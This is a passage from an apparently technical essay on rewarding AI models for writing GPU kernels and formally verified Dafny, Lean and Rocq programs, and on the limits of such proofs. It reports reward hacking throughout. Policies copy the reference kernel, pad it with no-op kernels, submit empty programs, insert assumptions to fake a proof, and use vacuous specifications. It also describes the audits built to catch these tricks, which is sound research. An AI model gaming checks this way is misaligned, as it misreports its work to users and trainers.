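| Adds up only half of the values | Wrong | Rejects |
| Leaves part of the output to old memory contents | Wrong | Rejects |
| Copies or calls the reference | Right | Accepts |
| Falls back on the reference when its own kernel fails | Right | Accepts |
| Calls the reference, then adds zeros in a new kernel | Right | Accepts |
| Runs a new kernel and discards its result | Right | Accepts |
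| Contains a new kernel that never runs | Right | Accepts |
| Replaces one trivial step and leaves the rest to PyTorch | Right | Accepts |

A better equivalence checker would not change the last six verdicts. Every program is equivalent to itself, so a complete checker must accept a copy of the reference. Driscoll and colleagues compared some kernels with themselves to check that Volta worked. Adding zeros doesn't change what a program computes, so no semantic property can distinguish the padded program from the original. The trainer wanted a new, faster kernel, but a program can be correct without containing one.

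Such programs can make up most of a model's apparent successes. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten attempts at each of KernelBench's level 2 tasks, which combine several operations. AutoTriton, a kernel-writing model trained by other researchers, appeared to solve 94% of the tasks. When Woo, Zhu and colleagues also required the new kernels to do the main computation, the figure fell to 1%. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model, it fell from 79% to 14%. The stricter check relied partly on a language model's judgment, so these figures are approximate, but judging errors could hardly explain such large drops.

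A copy of the reference is useless but harmless to someone who only wants to run the program, whereas a wrong kernel can corrupt the results. Copying mainly harms training. When Liu and colleagues turned off their check for hacks, the model stopped improving after about 50 training steps. Policies can also make a program's measured running time shorter than its real one, and an equivalence checker does not examine timing.

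### Checking that a new kernel does the work

Trainers have added further checks, and each catches some of these programs. Baronio and colleagues give no reward to code that contains PyTorch operations or a fallback. Tehrani and colleagues trace which parts of a program refer to which others, and reject the program if no chain of references reaches a new kernel. This misses a program that mentions its kernel in a branch that never runs. Liu and colleagues run the program and record which kernels start, which catches the unused branch but misses a kernel that only adds zeros. Tehrani and colleagues also ask GPT-5 whether a kernel does anything meaningful, so their reward depends partly on a language model's judgment.

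To discourage trivial kernels, Liu and colleagues changed the reward for a correct program to

R = 1 + speedup + (share of GPU time spent in the new kernels),

with the speedup capped at 3. In one lazy program, the new kernel took up 0.014% of the GPU time. In a better solution to the same task, the new kernels took up 86%.

This reward can favour a slower program. A lazy submission that runs at the reference's speed earns about 2. A submission that runs at 0.6 times that speed but spends 86% of its time in its own kernels earns 2.46. A trainer might accept this to make the model practise writing kernels, but a user who wants fast code would not. The full training method still produced faster programs in the experiments. For the smaller model, the share of level 2 attempts that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0%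 afterwards.

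## Paying only for proved programs: reinforcement learning with Dafny

Volta can decide whether two kernels are equivalent because it excludes most programs. A proof checker can handle almost any kind of program because whoever submits the program must also supply the proof. A correct program therefore earns no reward until its author, whether a person or a policy, finds a proof that the checker accepts.

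Dafny is a programming language designed for such proofs. Programmers write the specification and some hints for the proof, called annotations, next to the code, and the verifier tries to complete the proof. Dafny's introductory guide describes this as replacing the burden of writing bug-free code with that of writing bug-free annotations. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported training language models to write Dafny programs, with a reward based on what the verifier could prove.

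### From a program to proof obligations

Their example is a method that looks for a value x in an array, a list whose entries are numbered from 0. In informal notation:

```
Find(a, x):
    i = 0
    while i < length of a:
        invariant 1: i is between 0 and the length of a
        invariant 2: none of the first i entries is x
        if entry i is x, return i
        i = i + 1
    return i
```

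The specification requires that the result i lie between 0 and the length of the array, that entry i be x if i is below the length, and that no earlier entry be x. *Find* therefore returns the first position of x, or the array's length if x is absent.

The two invariants are annotations and have no effect when the program runs. A loop invariant is a statement that is true when the loop begins and stays true after every pass. From the code, the specification and the invariants, Dafny derives these proof obligations:

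| What Dafny must prove | Why it is true |
|---|---|
| Both invariants hold at the start | i is 0, and there are no entries before entry 0 |
| Reading entry i is safe | i is at least 0 by invariant 1, and below the length because the loop is still running |
| Each pass preserves the invariants | i was below the length and entry i was not x, so i can go up by 1 |
| An early return meets the specification | Entry i is x, and by invariant 2 no earlier entry is |
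| A normal exit meets the specification | i has reached the length, and by invariant 2 x is not in the array |
| The loop ends | The length minus i shrinks with each pass and cannot fall below 0 |

Dafny passes these statements to an automatic solver. Each one covers at most one pass through the loop, but together they prove *Find* correct for arrays of every length.

### Why loop invariants are hard to find

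According to lecture notes from Purdue University, a tool can work out the rest of such a proof automatically once it has the loop invariant. Without one, the tool would have to follow the loop through an unknown number of passes. Dafny instead assumes only that, when a loop ends, its invariants hold and its condition is false. In an example from the slides *06 Dafny Loops*, x starts at 0 and a loop runs while x is even, with the invariant that x is between 0 and 20. After the loop, Dafny can conclude only that x is an odd number in that range. It cannot prove that x is 19, even if the loop always stops there.

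An invariant can also be true but useless. Suppose we replaced invariant 2 with "if i equals the length of a, then x is not in the array". This is true throughout every run of *Find*, and at the end it implies that x is absent. But it fails the preservation test, because just before the last pass it doesn't rule out x among the earlier entries, so checking the final entry isn't enough to show that x is absent. The author has to find a stronger statement that carries information from each pass to the next, which may not appear in the specification.

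No algorithm can do this for every correct program, since one that did, together with a solver, could confirm every correct version of *Lapse*.

### Correct programs that earn nothing

A verifier can reject a correct program because the proof is incomplete, the solver runs out of time, or no proof exists in the verifier's logic.

Ma and colleagues print two attempts at a task in which the model was given correct code that decides whether a value occurs exactly once in an array, and had to write only the annotations. In one attempt, the model's fourth submission passed. In the other, it made 18 submissions over 21 turns and never passed, although it had found the right invariants. The proof lacked one line, stating that the first i entries are the whole array once i has reached the array's length. Dafny could confirm this fact, but did not use it until the program stated it. The successful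 attempt scored 3 and the other scored 1, although both had the same correct code.

When a Dafny check times out, the annotations may be sufficient and the solver merely slow. Ma and colleagues stopped each check after 30 seconds and counted a timeout as a failure. According to Dafny's documentation, the verifier by default combines all the assertions in a definition into one batch, and splitting the batch sometimes speeds up verification. Solving time can also vary from run to run. The notes to Darum, a tool for studying how much computation Dafny proofs take, describe timeouts that appear and disappear while the programmer edits a different part of the file. A reward with a tight time limit is therefore partly random.

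Ma and colleagues also used Nagini, a verifier for Python, with a limit of 90 seconds. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) timed Nagini on reference solutions to 500 tasks. The median was 18.4 seconds, but the slowest took 288.6 seconds, so at that speed a 90-second limit would reject a known correct answer. The training system, however, made each check roughly ten times faster by keeping Nagini running between checks.

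As with Lean, some correct programs have no proof that the verifier would accept. Adding an axiom might make a proof possible, but a policy allowed to add axioms could add false ones. The verifier's output doesn't distinguish a program that has no acceptable proof from one whose proof is incomplete, since in both cases it reports an unproved obligation or runs out of time.

### Rewarding part of a proof

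With a pass-or-fail reward, a policy learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail. If a policy proves a program in 3% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 78% of the time. Ma and colleagues therefore gave partial credit based on the share of proof obligations a submission meets.

They sort obligations into five categories. For a category c, let N_c be the number of obligations in the task and e_c the number that the verifier reports as unproved. The score for that category is

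r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c,

and the obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these scores over the categories that occur in the task. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions, which are demands on the result, have weight 1. Preconditions, which a caller must satisfy, and safety checks have weight 0.5, and loop invariants and termination have weight 0.25. Suppose a task has four postconditions and two preconditions, and a submission fails one of each. Its ratio is (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67.

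The counts N_c come from the task and are fixed before the model starts. If they came from the submission, a policy could fill its program with invariants whose condition is just "true" and get credit for proving them.

In a second kind of task, called annotation repair, the model receives correct code and writes only the proof. Here the software also tests whether the model's annotations imply those in a hidden reference proof, by inserting each reference annotation as a separate assertion. Inserting it as another loop invariant would make the test too easy, because the verifier could then assume the annotation held before a loop iteration when proving that it held afterwards.

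The failed attempt at the array task shows a weakness in the partial credit. The score rose from 0.67 to 1 when the model added an assertion that Dafny could not prove. Dafny reports a failed assertion once and then assumes it is true, so the postcondition no longer counted as unproved. That assertion was true, but a false one would probably have the same effect, and a policy might then earn the full 1 point of partial credit for wrong programs. A policy that did this every time would average 1 point, more than the 0.9 averaged by a policy that proves 30% of its programs, for 3 points each, and scores 0 on the rest.

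### Keeping the specification fixed

A verifier checks whatever program and specification it receives. A policy that can edit the specification can replace a hard requirement with an easy one, and a policy that can add assumptions can assume what it was supposed to prove. In both cases the verifier works correctly, but the result is worthless. In one recorded attempt, the model submitted an essentially empty program, and the verifier reported success because there was nothing left to prove.

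Ma and colleagues therefore audit every submission. One check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, ignoring differences such as spacing and comments. Another looks for language features that make the verifier accept a statement without proof, such as assumptions, axioms and instructions to skip part of the program. Both checks concern the program's text, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule them out. However, if the list of forbidden features is incomplete, a wrong program could still earn the full reward.

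The score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1 × (specification changed) − 3 × (proof assumed) + 2 × (verified honestly),

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The weights produce this order:

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Proves the program against the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Submits an honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Gets the program verified by changing the specification | −1 to 0 |
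| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should have proved | −2 or less |

The empty program scored −0.6. Without the audit it would have earned the bonus for a complete proof.

One task shows why the penalty for assumptions is so large. Its specification required a number strictly between two bounds, but no such number existed, so no program could meet it. The model worked this out and inserted an assumption that made the verifier report success. After the audit rejected the program, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass. Such behaviour became rarer with training. Before training, models failed the audit in 10% to 45% of their DafnyBench submissions, depending on their size, and the largest model's rate later fell to nearly zero.

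### A separate model for proofs

The models were better at writing code than at proving it. Ma and colleagues first trained one model on annotation repair, then stopped updating it and used it as an assistant while training another to write whole programs. For every submission, the assistant replaced the annotations with its own and left the code unchanged. The software scored both versions and kept the higher score, so bad replacements could not reduce the reward.

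This arrangement also gives a rough measure of how often correct code went unproved. In 165 of 1,589 held-out DafnyBench attempts, or about 10%, the policy's own version failed and the assistant's version passed. The true share of correct but rejected programs may be higher, because the assistant also missed some proofs.

### Results

DafnyBench is a collection of Dafny programs written by people, mostly textbook algorithms and small libraries. Ma and colleagues removed the code and proofs from 750 of them, kept the specifications, and set aside 124 for testing. The table compares training methods for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

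| Share of held-out DafnyBench tasks proved | Code and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Trained to imitate reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Reward based on obligations | 93.5% | 76.7% |

The pass-or-fail run used the same environment, the same number of training steps and an assistant trained in the same pass-or-fail way, so the gap of 22.5 points is good evidence that partial credit helps on this task. When the model had to write only the proof, partial credit added 1.5 points, or about two tasks. Each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, which makes all the trained results look somewhat better than they would on new tasks.

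The trained model also improved on collections that were not part of its training. On a set of Rust programs, whose language and verifier were also absent from training, its success rate at writing both code and proof rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

The other main benchmark, SWE-Proof, starts from 500 bug reports in open-source Python projects. For each one, Ma, Mikek and colleagues wrote a formal specification of the behaviour that the fix requires. The model has to write a small Python program and prove with Nagini that it meets the specification. Training raised the success rate on held-out tasks from 56.3% to 100%. There are 109 held-out tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3%. The rates may come from a smaller sample, since 18 successes out of 32 would give that figure. With 32 tasks, a policy whose true success rate was 91% would score 100% about one time in twenty.

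### From a proved program to a repaired project

A perfect score on SWE-Proof doesn't mean that the model fixed every bug. The proof concerns a small, separate program that models the relevant behaviour, while the bug is in the project's own code. Ma, Mikek and colleagues state that if the small program is proved and the change to the project is equivalent to it, the change will pass the project's tests. They don't prove the equivalence, but check it by running both versions on many inputs and having language models look for differences.

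Ma and colleagues tested the complete task by asking the model for both a proved program and a patch, the actual change to the project. They started from the model already trained on SWE-Proof and graded the patch with tests the model could not see.

| Share of the 109 held-out issues | Before further training | Last evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Nagini program proved | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| Patch passed the withheld tests | 59.6% | 72.5% |

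The model proved fewer programs once it also had to explore and repair a project, which explains part of the gap between 100% and 72.5%. The rest comes from the unproved link between program and patch. In the last evaluation, the model proved 95 programs but only 79 patches passed, so at least 16 patches failed even though their programs were proved.

The rise from 59.6% to 72.5% doesn't show that writing proofs improves patches, because training also rewarded patches directly for passing tests. Patches didn't clearly improve in a run without the proof assistant, but that run also started from a different model.

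### Partial credit in an earlier Dafny study

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, May 2026) describes a simpler reward for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. The software rejected changes to the specification and some ways of switching off the proof. The model had one attempt at each program.

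The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Partial credit explains little of this, because an average of 0.581 requires at least 53% of the programs to verify even if all the others compile. But when Tan examined the recorded answers to five tasks, he found that the model could satisfy some of the specifications without solving the intended problem. One specification required only a non-negative number, so the model returned 0. Another included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Dafny correctly accepted these programs because they met their specifications.

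Tan then used a language model to remove tasks with weak or overly revealing specifications and repeated the training on 919 tasks from a wider collection. The average reward began at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Because programs earn partial credit for compiling, a policy whose programs nearly all compiled but never verified would also earn about 0.097. Tan summarizes the final reward as a pass rate of 9.7%, but we can't tell from the reward alone whether any program verified.

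The flat reward of 0.1 is the same for a program one assertion short of a proof as for one that proves nothing. Ma and colleagues' obligation ratio is usually higher for the first program, so training can reinforce progress towards a proof. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Ma and colleagues' own comparison with a pass-or-fail reward is better evidence of that effect.

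Tan's final experiment used a larger model and allowed it up to four attempts per task, showing it Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks it eventually proved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. But 87 of the 90 successes in the recorded validation attempts came on the first try. The model had become better at writing programs that verify immediately, but it still rarely repaired a failed proof.

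### What undecidability costs

If the verifier and the audit work as intended, the only effect of undecidability is that the verifier rejects some correct programs, and many of the rejections in these experiments were avoidable. In the most common failure that Ma and colleagues describe, the policy runs out of turns near a gap it has already located. A better policy or a higher turn limit can recover many such cases. Improving the policy or a fixed verifier's solver cannot recover correct programs that have no proof in the verifier's logic.

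The experiments provide little evidence of how common those programs are, because the benchmark builders started from programs with accepted reference proofs. This makes training practical, since nearly every task has an answer that can earn the full reward, but it also excludes the tasks where undecidability would cause the most problems.

The reward also favours programs that are easy to prove. This does no harm for squaring, because *Multiply* needs no loop invariant and is also faster than *Add-up*. For sorting, a slow and simple method may need fewer annotations than a fast one, and it earns the same reward unless the specification limits running time. A trainer can add a reward for speed, but the fast program still needs a proof. On a new task with no reference proof, the trainer could not tell from a long series of failures whether the policy needs more practice or the task has no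 answer that the verifier can accept.

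## What an accepted proof establishes: two studies from autumn 2026

Every Dafny task in the training experiments came with a specification, but most existing software has none, so anyone who wants to prove something about it must first choose a property to prove. In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem chose the absence of crashes, a property that suits almost any program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

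### No crash on any input

The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes a string of bytes to the library. Fuzzing shows only that the program did not crash on the inputs it received. The researchers turned the tests into specifications that cover every input up to 64 MB. The number of such inputs is finite but has more than 150 million digits.

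EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proved property as a normal exit without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is, for example, a read outside the memory the program may use, and an assertion is a check the programmer wrote into the code. The proofs cover 239 entry points and guarantee nothing about a library function that none of them reaches.

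Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts their total length at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. But 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million, which is much closer to OpenNET's total. Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs.

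According to OpenNET, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others were logic errors.

### Why Rice's theorem permits these proofs

Whether an arbitrary program exits normally is undecidable, since *Wait* exits normally exactly when M halts on w. Claude had an easier task, because it only had to find proofs for particular programs. It could use a different argument for each one, and it could leave a library undecided if it found neither a proof nor a bug.

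The property is also weaker than correctness. Proving that a program never reads past the end of an array requires showing that an index stays below the array's length, which often takes no understanding of what the program's output means. Proofs of stronger properties are possible too. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, meets the format's published standard. Rice's theorem doesn't rule that out either, because the proof is again about one program.

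The limits on input and memory make the question decidable in principle, as they did for the 32-bit version of *Root*. This explains little about the project's success, because no computer could try all the inputs. The limits also make the theorems weaker than "this library never crashes", since a program proved safe for files up to 64 MB could still fail on a larger one.

Finally, the researchers could change the code. If a proof attempt fails because the program has a bug, a programmer can fix the bug and prove the repaired version correct. Programmers can also rewrite a safe program that is hard to prove safe, as they do for the eBPF verifier, whereas an exact checker would have to accept the original.

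### Bugs that never cause a crash

*Double* and *Table* never crash. A compression library that returned an empty file for every input could also be proved never to crash, so a reward for such proofs would be as easy to exploit as a reward for packet filters that pass the eBPF verifier.

Less extreme errors of this kind are common in real software. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and they are hard to rule out with a specification because developers often never wrote the rules down.

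### The machine inside the theorem

A proof about compiled code needs a mathematical description of the machine that runs it. The theorems about the 123 libraries apply to a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design with a comparatively simple instruction set. The researchers worked with machine instructions, so they did not have to trust a compiler. Keles adds that one model of the machine can replace a separate model for each programming language.

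The theorems then hold for the real machine only as far as it behaves like the model. OpenNET lists three things that the model leaves out:

- several threads running at once
- dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared library code when it starts
- hardware that misbehaves

These exclusions matter because few people run the libraries as the proofs assume. Anthropic noted that most people run them "on x86 or ARM and dynamically link them against glibc" (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Most computers and phones use x86 or ARM processors, and most Linux systems use glibc as their C library. The proofs covered programs built with musl, a simpler C library.

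Leip compares two versions of the function that tests whether two pieces of text are equal. The musl version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions, including four jumps. The version that glibc selects on the x86 processor Leip's team used has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. A proof about the short version establishes nothing about the long one, even though the library's source code is the same in both cases.

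Leip's team, from the security firms Zellic and V12, has since proved a security property of a complete x86 program built with glibc. Their theorem covers every run, from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits. It assumes one specific processor, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code begins, though it limits what the program may do in that case. These conditions are not flaws in the proof, but someone who heard only that the program was "formally verified" would probably not guess them.

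Bugs can also be in software whose correctness is assumed rather than proved. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, an implementation of zlib in Lean. The essay *who watches the watchers* reports that fuzzing then found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover. The runtime is the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs.

Unlike proofs about compiled code, many AI-written proofs concern a model's own description of a program, not the program that runs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects cases in which that description was wrong. In one case, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database, keeps copies of its data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method from the appendix of the paper that introduced it. The description passed every check but had little to do with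 Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code.

### Accepted by the verifier, but proved against what?

The library project's specification was weak but clear. In Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, the problem is that a program can pass a verifier with hardly any specification at all. They separate three questions about a program that a model has written in Dafny:

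- Does the verifier accept it?
- Does the proved contract refer to the specification?
- Does the specification say what the user meant?

A contract here is the set of conditions attached to a piece of code. This one, for squaring, demands nothing of the result:

```
predicate Good(n: nat, r: nat) { true }

method Square(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
    ensures Good(n, r)
{
    r := n + n;
}
```

The "ensures" line is the postcondition. It requires *Good* to be true of the input n and the result r, but *Good* is true of any two numbers. Every program that halts and returns a natural number therefore meets this contract, so Dafny correctly accepts *Double*. Dafny would also accept *Double* without this line.

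Vempaty and colleagues first rebuilt a published system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, repairs it until it verifies, and has Dafny translate it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and collected ten programs for each problem in three sets of short coding exercises. The last two rows of the table show shares of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
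|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| With any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| With a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten "verified" programs therefore had no postcondition. Dafny had mainly proved that these programs halt and do nothing illegal, such as reading outside an array. This is close to what Claude proved about the 123 libraries, but it does not prove that the programs' answers are right.

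The prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example had no postcondition and gave the expected answers as tests, and the model copied this format. During verification, Dafny assumes that such tests pass, and it checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting a single verification rate, not the original system. They used only one model and didn't try a different prompt to check whether the first one was the cause.

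On HumanEval, 94.2% of the accepted programs without a postcondition passed the benchmark's tests, compared with 80.2% of those with one. Writing postconditions may not have caused the difference, since the model may have written more of them for harder problems. The evidence that the programs were correct came almost entirely from the tests rather than the proofs.

### What a check of the text can miss

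The last row of the table comes from an automatic test that Vempaty and colleagues call the ensures-binding gate. It checks the program's text and accepts the program if at least one postcondition names a predicate or function defined in the separate specification file. This takes less than ten milliseconds per component.

The gate makes both kinds of error. If *Good* were defined in the specification file, the gate would accept the contract above. It would reject a contract with the postcondition "r is n × n", which completely specifies squaring but names nothing from the file. So the figures of 1.9% to 2.7% do not mean that the other contracts were all empty. Only programs with a postcondition could have been proved to give correct answers, and the share of such programs was low on every benchmark.

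A better test could detect that *Good* is empty, but no algorithm can detect every empty contract. Take the contract "if D(x, y) = 0, return 1", where D is a polynomial as in *Root*. If D has no solution in natural numbers, every program that halts meets the contract. If D has a solution, a program that always returns 0 violates it. An algorithm that detected every empty contract would therefore decide Hilbert's tenth problem.

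Vempaty and colleagues studied the third question with their own system, VCG, in which separate agents write the specification, the code and the proof. VCG ships a component as verified only if it passes the gate. They ran VCG on two sets of Rust exercises, kept the programs in which every component was verified, and ran those programs on tests withheld from the system.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LeetCode part) |
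|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified, but failed the hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

When a verified program fails a test, an obvious possible cause is a specification that is too weak. In one example from the paper, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification uses a predicate, *MaxCorrect*, that accepts any number that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 is therefore verified. But a failed test can also come from an error in the translation to Rust, in the test software or in the expected answers, and Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause.

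Passing the tests doesn't show that the specification was right either. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535, or 40.7%, also passed a stricter evaluation. Part of that evaluation turns the postcondition into a small program and checks that it accepts known right answers and rejects known wrong ones. This tests the specification directly, but only on the answers included in the check.

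### Two separate gaps

Undecidability limits how well an algorithm can check a program against a given specification. Most of the failures in *Verified but Vacuous* don't come from this limit, because the programs Dafny accepted did meet their contracts. An exact checker would have returned the same verdicts. It would accept *Double* under the contract *Good* and the program that returns 0 under *MaxCorrect*.

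Squaring is the opposite case, since its specification is right but has no exact checker. A wrong specification and the lack of an exact checker are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Setting the specification in advance, as in the Dafny training, prevents the policy from replacing it with an easier one, but that specification may itself be wrong. The kernels that called the reference program did not expose any weakness in equivalence checking either.

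A policy that writes its own specification can also earn reward by weakening the theorem, and Tolmach and Klaus recount an experiment that shows how harmless a weakened theorem can look. Researchers gave a model a deliberately false step of algebra: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model translated the step into Lean and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement is vacuously true and has a valid proof.

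### Are specifications easier to review than code?

One answer is that people can review the specification and leave the proof to a checker. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) bases its case for AI-written proofs partly on this division of labour. A proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, and writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof by hand. People would then need to read only the specification, which is shorter than the proof.

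The requirement that a program never crashes can be stated in one sentence, and the same sentence covers every library. Google DeepMind verified security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, and *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or one for every 250 lines of proof, made up of the specifications and a model of the ARM processor. Leip points out that the processor model only has to be written once, since later proofs can reuse it.

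The company Succinct had a similar experience when it used Claude to formalise a cryptographic protocol. Its report, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, says that most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. People may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for a full protocol, but the team found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

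These comparisons are between specifications and proofs, but a reviewer who doesn't read the specification would usually read the code instead. For squaring, the specification and *Multiply* are the same length. A specification saves the reader effort when it is much simpler than the program, as with sorting, where "the same items in increasing order" covers every fast and complicated method. Also, 26,000 lines is far more than most reviewers can read carefully. Even in a short specification, a reviewer can easily overlook an error, such as the type of x in the algebra example, which was the only mistake.

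For language models, writing specifications has not been clearly easier than writing code. On *Verina*, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model at the time wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, but specifications that were neither too weak nor too strong for only 51.0%, according to *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI*. That model is now far out of date, but in more recent results from Tolmach and Klaus, one agent got 89.5% of a set of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, while only 60.5% of its statements were faithful to the originals. In another study, language models that reviewed specifications for Rust programs missed a quarter of the faulty ones, so a trainer cannot simply rely on a second model to review specifications.

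Testing can find some of the errors that reading misses. Alongside the library proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. According to OpenNET, the researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so programs were all known edge cases. If these differences came from the description, the proof could not have revealed them, because it shows only that the interpreter follows that description.

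This kind of test needs something to compare the specification with. For Python it was CPython, and for the coding exercises it was known right and wrong answers, but a new program often has neither an existing implementation nor known answers. Keles argues that the difficulty grows as software gets closer to its users. A formula can describe the precise job of a database but not what makes a user interface good, so a proof can cover only some of the interface's properties.
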